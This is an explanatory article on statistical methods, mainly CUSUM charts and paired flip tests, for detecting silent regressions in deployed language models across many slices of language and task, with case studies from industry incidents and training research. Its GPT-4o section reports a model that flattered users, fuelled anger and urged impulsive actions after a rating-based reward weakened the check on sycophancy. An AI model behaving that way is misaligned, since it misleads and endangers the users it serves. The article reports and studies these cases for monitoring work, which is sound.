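# Sparse change-point detection for silent regressions in deployed AI models

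## What is a silent regression, and why can the average score miss it?

A silent regression is a decline in a deployed AI model's behaviour that produces no error message and that nobody announced or noticed when it began. Companies often update large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and an update that improves a model overall can still make it worse at a few kinds of request. Statisticians address a similar problem with sparse change-point detection methods, which monitor many series of measurements at once for a change that affects only a few of them. Much of this work was developed with sensor networks in mind. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a seismic array at Long Beach with about 5,300 sensors that record continuously. The same methods might catch a silent regression if each sensor is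 replaced by one part of a model's behaviour, such as its answers in one language on one kind of task.

Some silent regressions are large. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies faults in the software that serves language models. With these faults, the software keeps accepting requests and returning answers without reporting an error, but the quality of the answers falls. The symptoms range from gibberish to slightly lower benchmark scores. One fault cut the Gemma 3 model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning. A loss that large shows up in any average as soon as someone measures it, but losses confined to a small part of the model's use are harder to find.

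### Slices and the average

A slice is a part of a model's use defined by language, task type, user group, or a combination of these. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) explain in *CASPER* why testers work at this level. A model's outputs vary by chance, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that anything broke, while the overall score is too coarse to show which behaviour got worse. Under the rule they describe, an update fails if performance on at least one slice drops below a set level, such as the previous version's score. Slices also matter for fairness. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is poor at recognising toxic comments about one demographic group.

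The scores recorded over time for one slice form a stream. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring deployed models through such streams and lists a subgroup's error rate among the scores worth tracking. The change-point is the time when the distribution of one or more streams changes.

A provider might score a model on 400 slices, one for each combination of 20 languages and 20 task types. Suppose an update lowers the score on medical questions by 5 percentage points in Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Icelandic, and leaves the other 396 slices unchanged. The average over all slices falls by 4 × 5 / 400 = 0.05 points. It falls by even less if the provider weights the average by traffic and few people ask medical questions in these languages.

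Chance variation can easily hide a 0.05-point fall in the average score. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly in every slice, and a monitor sends each slice 100 fresh probe prompts a day (test prompts used only for monitoring), a slice's daily score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The average is based on 40,000 answers, so its standard deviation is only 0.2 points. The damage is therefore 1.25 standard deviations in each of the four slices, but only 0.25 in the average.

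More generally, if s of p slices each lose δ points, and each slice has independent noise of σ points, the average loses sδ/p points and has noise of σ/√p. Its signal-to-noise ratio is (s/√p) × (δ/σ), compared with δ/σ for a single damaged slice. Averaging therefore beats looking at a single damaged slice only when s is larger than √p, which is 20 in this example.

Statisticians use the same dividing line to separate sparse changes from dense ones. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) follows the convention that a change is sparse when the number of affected streams is far below the square root of the total, and dense when it is far above. Strictly, this definition applies as the number of streams grows without limit, so for 400 slices it is a rule of thumb, by which a change in four slices is clearly sparse. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream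 Quickest Change Detection*, simulated changes of equal total size in 1, 25, 50 or all of 100 streams. The procedures designed for sparse changes raised the alarm fastest when few streams had changed, but lost that advantage as the number rose.

An average can also stay level because improvements cancel out regressions, and this can hide much more than dilution does. A flip is a prompt that only one of two model versions answers correctly. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that after a small open model learned to answer medical exam questions, 3.56% of its answers across four other tasks went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, for a net gain of 0.05 points. Ordinary version updates also produce flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of open models on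 164 programming problems. In each of five updates, the old version had solved at most 125 problems, and the new version failed at least 10 of those. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose flip rates may differ.

Answers can flip without the change being sparse. If gained answers offset lost ones in every kind of request, the score for each slice stays level, and so does the average. A slice monitor can catch only losses that are concentrated in some slices, and someone has to define those slices in advance. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it is often hard to know beforehand which groups of data matter. A slice that mixes affected and unaffected requests dilutes the loss, just as the overall average does.

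### Following one slice with a CUSUM

In the example a damaged slice loses 5 points while its score varies by 4 points from day to day. One bad day proves little, but a run of bad days does. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0.

Here x_t is the day's shortfall below the usual score, in standard deviations. A score of 76 against the usual 80 gives x = 1, and a score of 84 gives x = −1. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

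Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the formula by starting from a plain running total of the x values. This total is not useful alone, because its variance grows every day and it wanders far from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting k each day pulls the total down, so that only a real and lasting shortfall can keep pushing it up. Resetting it to zero whenever it would turn negative stops earlier good days from masking a later decline. The best k is half the shift, δ, that one wants to detect. For normally distributed scores, the logarithm of how many times more likely a day's score is with a shift of δ than without one is δ(x − δ/2), so adding up x − δ/2 amounts to adding up the evidence for a shift.

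The example below follows a damaged slice for eight invented days, with the update arriving between day 4 and day 5. It uses h = 2.849 and k = 0.5, which suits a fall of one standard deviation.

| Day | Score | x_t | S_(t−1) + x_t − 0.5 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 83 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 82 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
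| 6 | 77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 72 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 74 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 (alarm) |

Day 3's score was as low as a typical score after the update, but only by chance, and the sum returned to zero the next day. None of the four scores after the update is remarkable alone. Even the 72 is only two standard deviations below the mean, and a score that low occurs by chance about one day in 44. Together, the four scores push the sum over the threshold on day 8. The sum was last at zero on day 4, so the estimated change-point is day 5, which is correct here.

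The detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm, three days in this case. Detection power is the probability of raising an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred. A CUSUM left running will eventually cross its threshold even on an undamaged slice, so its power is meaningful only with a deadline, such as an alarm within a week of the update. The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm. In Bourazas's table of thresholds for k = 0.5, h = 2.849 gives an average run length of 100 days, and h = 5.071 gives 1,000. With the higher threshold, the damaged slice above would still not have triggered an alarm by day 8.

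Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely, and no setting avoids this trade-off. Xie and colleagues illustrate it with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too small to see in a plot of the data. At one threshold, their CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations after it happened. At half that threshold, it would have reacted sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm nearly 400 observations before the shift.

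The published run lengths also assume that one day's score is independent of the next. Bourazas shows that when successive observations have a correlation of 0.5, a chart designed for a run length of 200 has an average run length of only 38.

### Four hundred charts at once

An average run length of 100 days means that each chart, restarted after every alarm, raises a false alarm on about 1% of days. Monitoring 400 slices with one such chart each therefore produces about four false alarms a day. If the slices vary independently, fewer than 2% of days have no false alarms.

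Suppose all four damaged slices raise an alarm within a week of the update. By then the undamaged slices have also raised about 28 alarms, so an engineer who investigates every alarm finds nothing wrong in seven cases out of eight. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a guarantee on each stream's average run length does not extend to the list of streams that the monitor reports. The natural measure for such a list is the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported slices that have not changed.

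Raising the threshold helps, at a price. For the whole set to average one false alarm per 100 days, each chart needs an average run length of 40,000 days. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas quotes, links run length to threshold:

ARL ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

With k = 0.5, this puts the threshold at about 8.7. That is only three times the old threshold for a run length 400 times as long, because run length grows exponentially with the threshold. Replacing k with k − δ in the same formula gives the average wait after a shift of δ. For a damaged slice in the example, the wait grows from about four and a half days to about twelve. Separate charts also don't combine evidence across slices, so even though four slices worsened on the same day for the same reason, each chart has to reach the high threshold on its own.

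### Known and unknown update times

The CUSUM statistic S_t is the largest total of x − k from any starting day up to the present, or zero if all those totals are negative. Computing it means searching every possible change-point, every day. A provider that knows when its model changed doesn't need this search. If it ships an update on a Tuesday, it can compare each slice's scores from before and after Tuesday, once per update. At a 1% error rate, 400 comparisons still yield four false alarms, but per update instead of per day. The provider still has to find out which slices changed, if any did.

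An outside user who reaches the model through the provider's API may not know when the model changed, though some providers publish the date. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company moved the model name "chat-latest" to a new version on 24 November, and warns that the version behind the name will change regularly. Google Cloud offers names for its Gemini models that automatically switch to the newest stable version. In both cases, a user's program can start using a different model with no change to the program itself, and the user has to look up the date of the switch.

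Other changes come without notice. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that users have no guarantee that the model behind an address stays the same, and that a provider may, for instance, quietly substitute a compressed version that is cheaper to run. These users have to treat every hour as a possible change-point. The monitor in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this by repeatedly comparing two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples.

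Providers, too, may not know when their model's answers changed. They know when they released a new model, but a compiler change or a routing error that sends requests to a misconfigured server can also alter the answers, and release calendars don't record routing errors. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its Claude models' responses for weeks before anyone detected them.

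## Do updates damage only a few related slices?

Methods for detecting sparse changes are useful only if real regressions affect few slices, and grouping slices helps only if the damaged ones are related. Some evidence comes from companies' explanations of regressions in their products. This sample is skewed because it includes only regressions that someone noticed, and a small loss in a rarely used language may go unnoticed. Researchers have also scored models on many benchmarks before and after a round of training. These comparisons reveal losses that no user complained about, though mostly in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

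### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces weeks of complaints from users of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, to three changes in the software around the models. Developers who used the same models through the company's API saw no decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. A message in the product had told users about the change, so this was not strictly a silent regression. Most users kept the default, so the regression was not sparse within Claude Code either.

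On 26 March Anthropic released code meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments masked it when staff tried to reproduce it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

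On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that the product sends with each request. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

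Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

Whether the idle-session bug counts as sparse depends on how the slices are drawn. It affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, whatever their language or task. Suppose that in each of the earlier grid's 400 slices, 5% of sessions resume after an idle hour, and those sessions lose 20 percentage points because of the bug. Every slice then loses 1 point, which is a quarter of its daily standard deviation of 4 points. The overall average also loses 1 point, but that is five times its standard deviation of 0.2. The change is dense on this grid, so the plain average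 is the better detector.

If the provider adds one slice made up only of resumed sessions, that slice loses the full 20 points. That drop is again five standard deviations, but with 100 probe prompts a day instead of 40,000. Both calculations assume that the probes imitate real sessions, including their idle hours. A monitor that opens a fresh session for every probe would never trigger the bug.

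### Faults that follow the hardware

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes similar trouble at Anthropic, where three bugs in the systems that serve its models overlapped in August and early September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives this figure.

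The harm was uneven across users and platforms. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The second bug, a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, began on 25 August. It sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug was a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable candidate when the model chose its next word. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it likely in some traffic to Sonnet 4 and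 Opus 3. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), gives no percentage of requests affected by this fault, only "some" between 26 August and 5 September.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This is unsurprising given the early misrouting rate of 0.8%. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and that misrouting is unrelated to what users ask. Even if every misrouted request had failed, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.64 points in each language and task. In the 400-slice example, that drop is about three standard deviations of the overall average but only a sixth of a standard deviation in any single slice. The true loss was presumably smaller, since a misrouted request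 could still get a usable answer.

These losses would have been concentrated in slices defined by server type, platform or software version. OpenAI's engineers checked similar slices when users complained about Codex, the company's coding assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team related hourly user retention to the model, software version, operating system, server cluster and hardware behind each request, and also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and the team retired them. A separate bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

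It did find a problem with compaction. When a conversation grows too long, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Accuracy fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. When traffic shifts into a weak slice like this, the average over all traffic can fall even if no slice gets worse, so a monitor that scores each slice separately would not detect a change-point.

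### Losses after multilingual training

Retraining changes the model itself, and the damage can depend on what a request is about. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) studied a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indian languages. The team trained it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The rewards covered mathematics, structured output, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions.

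The score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems in English, rose from 48.69 to 84.76. XQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a given passage, and its F1 score measures overlap with the correct answer. F1 rose by 11.71 points in English but fell from 36.51 to 17.19 in Indian languages. On IndicQA, a similar test, F1 fell by 8.64 points. The full results cover 33 benchmarks, excluding a test of social bias. Scores fell by more than 2 points on four of them and by 0.12 on one, and improved on the other 28.

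| Kind of task | Change in English | Change in Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage (XQuAD, F1) | +11.71 | −19.32 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro, IndicMMLU-Pro) | +10.59 | +21.81 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MGSM) | +6.80 | +5.00 |
| Following instructions (IFEval, IFEval-Hindi) | +16.45 | −2.12 |

Neither the language, the task nor the presence of a source text explains the losses by itself. The model improved at knowledge questions and arithmetic in Indian languages, and at finding answers in English passages. It also improved at two tasks that start from a source text, gaining 21.78 points on translation into Indian languages and 5.81 on summarisation across languages. Results for instruction following in Indian languages were mixed, with a gain of 12.36 points on one translated test and a loss of 7.47 on another test.

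The damage therefore occurs in particular combinations of language and task. A monitor with a single score for all Indian languages would have missed it, because the 13 benchmarks that involve those languages rose by an unweighted average of about 5.8 points, although this average mixes several scoring scales.

Much of the XQuAD loss came with a switch to English. The model answered 91.7% of the Indian-language questions in English, up from 8.7%. Raj and colleagues suggest that the rewards allowed this. A model could satisfy the structured-output and tool-use graders with English names and machine-readable fields, and no reward depended on answering in the user's language. When the model answered the same training prompt in both Latin and non-Latin script, the Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average. This is only an association, because the answers could also differ in correctness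 and length.

The team trained a second version from the same starting point, adding instruction-following tasks in Indian languages and a reward for using the right script. It scored 11 to 27 points higher than the first version on the four damaged benchmarks. But it scored 13.92 points lower on MMLU-Pro, 13.06 lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and about 9 and 10 points lower on two mathematics competitions.

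The two versions had almost identical pooled averages, 0.661188 and 0.661233, but the second version scored lower on 21 of the 33 benchmarks. Large gains on other benchmarks offset these losses, so a provider that switched to the second version and watched only the average would have missed them.

The team then trained the second version against a learned judge of answer quality, and F1 on the weak slice, XQuAD in Indian languages, fell again, from 50.44 to 17.67 within 20 training steps. Meanwhile, the score on one test of instruction following in those languages rose by about 4 points. In this model at least, two quite different rewards damaged the same slice, so a record of past damage might help to decide which slices to watch.

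These results come from one model family, and the main comparisons rest on a single training run per version, with no error margins for individual benchmarks. The scores also may not be fully comparable, because the paper's text describes separate evaluation campaigns run weeks apart, while the caption to the full results describes a single campaign. The team could not recover which test items each campaign used, so nobody can now pair the two versions' answers prompt by prompt. An earlier analysis mistakenly used a different checkpoint as the baseline, and correcting this changed a loss of 10.87 points on cross-language summarisation into the gain of 5.81. The 19-point fall on XQuAD is large enough to take seriously, but the 2-point fall on Hindi instructions could be noise.

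Nearly all of the MATH gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in the box that the grader checks. It did this 91.6% of the time after training, up from 55.2% before. Accuracy among boxed answers hardly changed.

### Which slices break depends on the model

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested many more combinations. They trained nine open models of up to 8 billion parameters on reasoning puzzles in 11 languages, one language at a time. In the main comparison, they rewarded models for answering correctly and for reasoning in English. The benefits spread widely across languages. Training in French raised scores on French puzzles by an average of 25.6 points, and training in Spanish raised scores on the same French puzzles by only one point less.

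Qwen3-8B's losses were narrower, affecting one kind of task across many languages. Averaged over the training languages, it lost 14.1 points on hard mathematics in the language it had trained in and 18.1 points in the others, while its scores on easy mathematics rose slightly. Training on English prompts mostly prevented the losses. Qwen3-8B-Base, a version of the same model without the later stages of training, gained about 17 points on the same hard problems.

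Other losses depended on the training language. The Qwen3 models that had been through those later stages did far worse on unfamiliar puzzles with English content after training in Swahili or Telugu, but not after training in any of the other nine languages. They kept their performance in the training language. When the researchers rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt instead of English, Swahili training made the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model worse at easy mathematics but not the 4-billion-parameter one, while Bengali training made only the larger model worse.

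A provider therefore can't assume that the slices that got worse in one model will also get worse in another. The exact pattern is uncertain, because Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also didn't use a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point and might have reduced the losses.

Monitoring only the requests on which the old version had low confidence would also miss some regressions. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old version's low confidence in a correct answer predicted that the new version would get it wrong. It did only partly, and the link weakened as the tasks got harder.

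### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was probably a dense change. The company rolled it out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April without announcing it, because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear to the company by Sunday 27 April, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

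The cause was general. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the update as an adjustment to the default personality, meant to work better across a variety of tasks. A personality change can show up in any conversation, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

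Neither account breaks the effect down by language or task, though, so we can only infer that it was dense. It was probably stronger in some slices than in others, because a request for personal advice gives a model more room to flatter than a request to fix a spreadsheet formula.

Even a change this broad passed OpenAI's checks. The company says its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. A sycophancy score averaged over all conversations might well have been enough to detect the change, and more slices would not have helped if each recorded only accuracy.

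### Sparse, grouped and dense patterns

The documented cases only partly support the premise that updates damage a few related slices. Retraining can damage a few related combinations of language and task, but it can also lower most scores at once. Faults in the surrounding software and hardware usually affect many languages and tasks, and look sparse only if the slices are defined by how the provider runs the model.

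| Case | What the damaged uses have in common | Pattern across languages and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First multilingual version | Indian languages, mainly with answers taken from a passage | Sparse and related |
| Qwen3-8B after puzzle training | Hard mathematics in many languages | One related group |
| Second multilingual version, compared with the first | Mostly knowledge, mathematics and code | Dense, with gains elsewhere |
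| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | Users who kept the default | Probably dense |
| Idle-session bug in Claude Code | Sessions resumed after an hour | Probably dense but faint |
| Claude routing error | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Probably dense but faint |
| GPT-4o update | The model's default personality | Probably dense, in a score that OpenAI did not track |

The damage in the first multilingual version is only just sparse by the square-root rule of thumb. Four of its 33 benchmarks fell by more than 2 points, and the square root of 33 is about 5.7. Benchmarks are also a poor substitute for slices of real use, because the number in each language or task depends on what researchers happened to build.

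In the 400-slice example, damage to one whole kind of task, such as hard mathematics in every language, affects 20 slices, which is exactly on the dividing line. Averaging all 400 slices therefore detects the loss no better than looking at a single damaged slice. If the slices vary independently, averaging only the 20 mathematics slices raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but the provider has to know in advance that those slices belong together.

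## How is a model's behaviour turned into streams of numbers?

Each slice needs a stream of scores before a monitor can combine slices. To produce the scores, someone has to choose prompts, collect the model's answers, grade them and compare the grades with a baseline. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a regression or hide a real one.

### Probe prompts and live traffic

A provider can score the model's responses to either probe prompts or a sample of real requests. Probe prompts can come with known correct answers, and if the prompts stay the same, a falling score cannot come from a change in what users ask. But they cover only the situations their writers thought of, which may not include a session resumed after an idle hour.

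Most requests in live traffic have no answer key, and the mix of requests changes. Suppose 70% of the requests in a slice of traffic are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other 30% are hard and it gets 60% right. Its accuracy on the slice is 81%. If the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, accuracy falls to 75%, although the model is the same.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) left a small question-answering model unchanged and began sending it harder questions, which triggered an alarm. Their monitor is meant to catch any harmful shift, so the alarm was correct. But a provider looking for regressions still has to find out whether the model or the traffic changed. It can replay the recent requests through the old version. If the old version does just as badly, the requests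 got harder.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Even with fixed prompts, scores vary from run to run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time.

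Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

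The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their prompt joins. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that wrongly rely on repeatable answers.

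Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A provider could run the slower software only for its probe prompts, but it would then be testing different software from what its users get.

Even repeatable answers would leave some noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the questions are only a sample of those that people could ask and some are harder than others. Asking the same 50 questions every day for a month averages away most of the prediction noise but none of the data noise. The provider learns very precisely how the model does on those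 50 questions, but they may not be typical of the slice.

### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Data noise shrinks when both versions of the model answer the same prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for regressions based on this idea. The test was designed for techniques that make a model more efficient, such as storing its weights with fewer digits, but it works for any update.

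The test starts by sorting the N prompts into a two-by-two table:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | d | b |
| Old version wrong | c | a |

Accuracy has fallen by (b − c)/N. The a and d prompts don't affect this difference, so only the b + c flips matter. If the update made the model neither better nor worse, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, and b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads. This is an exact, one-sided form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of a normal approximation, and one-sided because it tests only for losses.

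The noise in the accuracy difference also depends on the flips. Count each lost answer as 1, each gained answer as −1 and every other prompt as 0. The square of this number is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is the flip rate. If accuracy hasn't changed, the number itself averages 0, and its variance is therefore equal to the flip rate. Averaging over N independent prompts divides the variance by N:

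variance of the accuracy difference = flip rate / N.

For a slice with 50 prompts and a 10% flip rate, the standard error is √(0.1/50), or about 4.5 points. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 50 prompts and each scored about 80%, it would have been √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/50), or 8 points. Pairing removes almost half the noise, but the remaining error is nearly as large as the 5-point loss in the running example.

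Comparing two models' scores prompt by prompt, called pairing, makes smaller differences detectable, and averaging over several answers per prompt helps further. Wang considers two typical models that each solve about half of a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired scores, the gap between them must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

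With enough prompts, the paired test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran part of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model at lower numerical precision and tested it on 20,282 questions. The change turned 453 right answers wrong and 395 wrong answers right, a fall in accuracy of 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.025. They count this as a significant degradation, but the evidence is modest, especially if a provider tests hundreds of slices at once. The evidence was much stronger when they made the same change to the smaller Llama 3.1 model. Out of 25,282 answers, 1,241 became wrong and 1,042 became right, a fall of 0.8 points with a p-value of 0.00002.

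The team also reran the smaller model unchanged, then ran it on different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, with losses and gains nearly balanced, and the test raised no false alarms. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from one benchmark of hard mathematics problems, where 6.6% of answers flipped. Four of the other five benchmarks had no flips. A monitor therefore needs to estimate the flip rate separately for each slice.

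One compressed version of the smaller model looks like a sparse change. Its accuracy over all six benchmarks fell by 0.1 points, with a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it got 17 questions wrong that the original model had got right, and only four the other way round. A second test by Kübler and colleagues calculates how often chance alone would make the worst of the six results this bad, and it gave a p-value of 0.014. This could still be luck, since they tested more than a dozen compressed models.

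### Which prompts to keep

Prompts that never flip take compute to run but add no evidence to the paired test, so Kübler and colleagues advise dropping those that are unlikely to flip. They had the smaller Llama model answer 12,032 questions ten times each with some randomness, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 that flipped when they lowered the model's precision. This filter cuts the number of questions by 43%, and it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 6% if it removes the same proportion of losses and gains.

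The advice suits compression, which disturbs every answer slightly, so the least stable answers change first. But a silent regression can spoil answers that had always been stable, for example when a model starts answering Hindi questions in English or a server has the wrong configuration. A monitor should therefore keep some prompts that the model reliably gets right.

### Slices with few prompts

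With 50 prompts and a 10% flip rate, a slice has about five flips. If all five are losses, the exact p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, so no result with five flips can reach the 1% level. The normal approximation gives 1.3% for the same data, which overstates the evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 400 slices below 1%, a simple correction requires a p-value of at most 0.000025 in a single slice, which takes at least 16 losses with no gains.

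Normal approximations also fail for the score of a single version. If a model answers all 50 prompts correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the slice's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. The exact 95% interval runs from 93% to 100%. In *Position*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) advise against the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the results, also perform poorly on small sets, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical methods were much more reliable.

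Evidence about a small slice can accumulate over several days. Suppose an update lowers a slice's score by 5 points and flips 10% of its prompts, with 7.5% losses and 2.5% gains. At 50 fresh prompts a day, a week yields about 35 flips, about 26 of them losses, which gives an exact p-value of 0.003. This is strong evidence if the slice was chosen beforehand, but among 400 undamaged slices, about one would show a result this extreme by chance.

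### Why a stored baseline causes trouble

Adding up results over many days helps only if the errors are independent from day to day. With a stored baseline, part of the error is the same every day. Suppose the provider grades 50 answers from the old version, stores the score, and then compares it with the new version's score on 50 fresh prompts a day. If the old version's true accuracy is 80%, the stored score has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the stored score is 5.7 points too high, an equally good new version will look 5.7 points worse on average every day. A CUSUM adds up these false shortfalls until it raises an alarm, and collecting more days of data makes the false drop look more certain.

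A longer baseline reduces the error slowly. In the example with 100 prompts a day and a daily standard deviation of 4 points, a 16-day baseline still has a standard error of 1 point. If the baseline is 1 point too high, Siegmund's approximation gives the CUSUM an average run length of about 35 days instead of 100.

Some monitors leave a margin for this error. The monitor in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) raises an alarm only when there is evidence that a slice has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of baseline answers and δ is the accepted probability that the margin is too small. With 1,000 answers and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. It doesn't shrink as the monitor runs, so a regression smaller than the margin can go undetected indefinitely.

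Reusing the same prompts every day pairs each new answer with the old version's stored answer to the same prompt. But chance variation in those stored answers still affects every later day's comparison, and so does any peculiarity of the chosen prompts.

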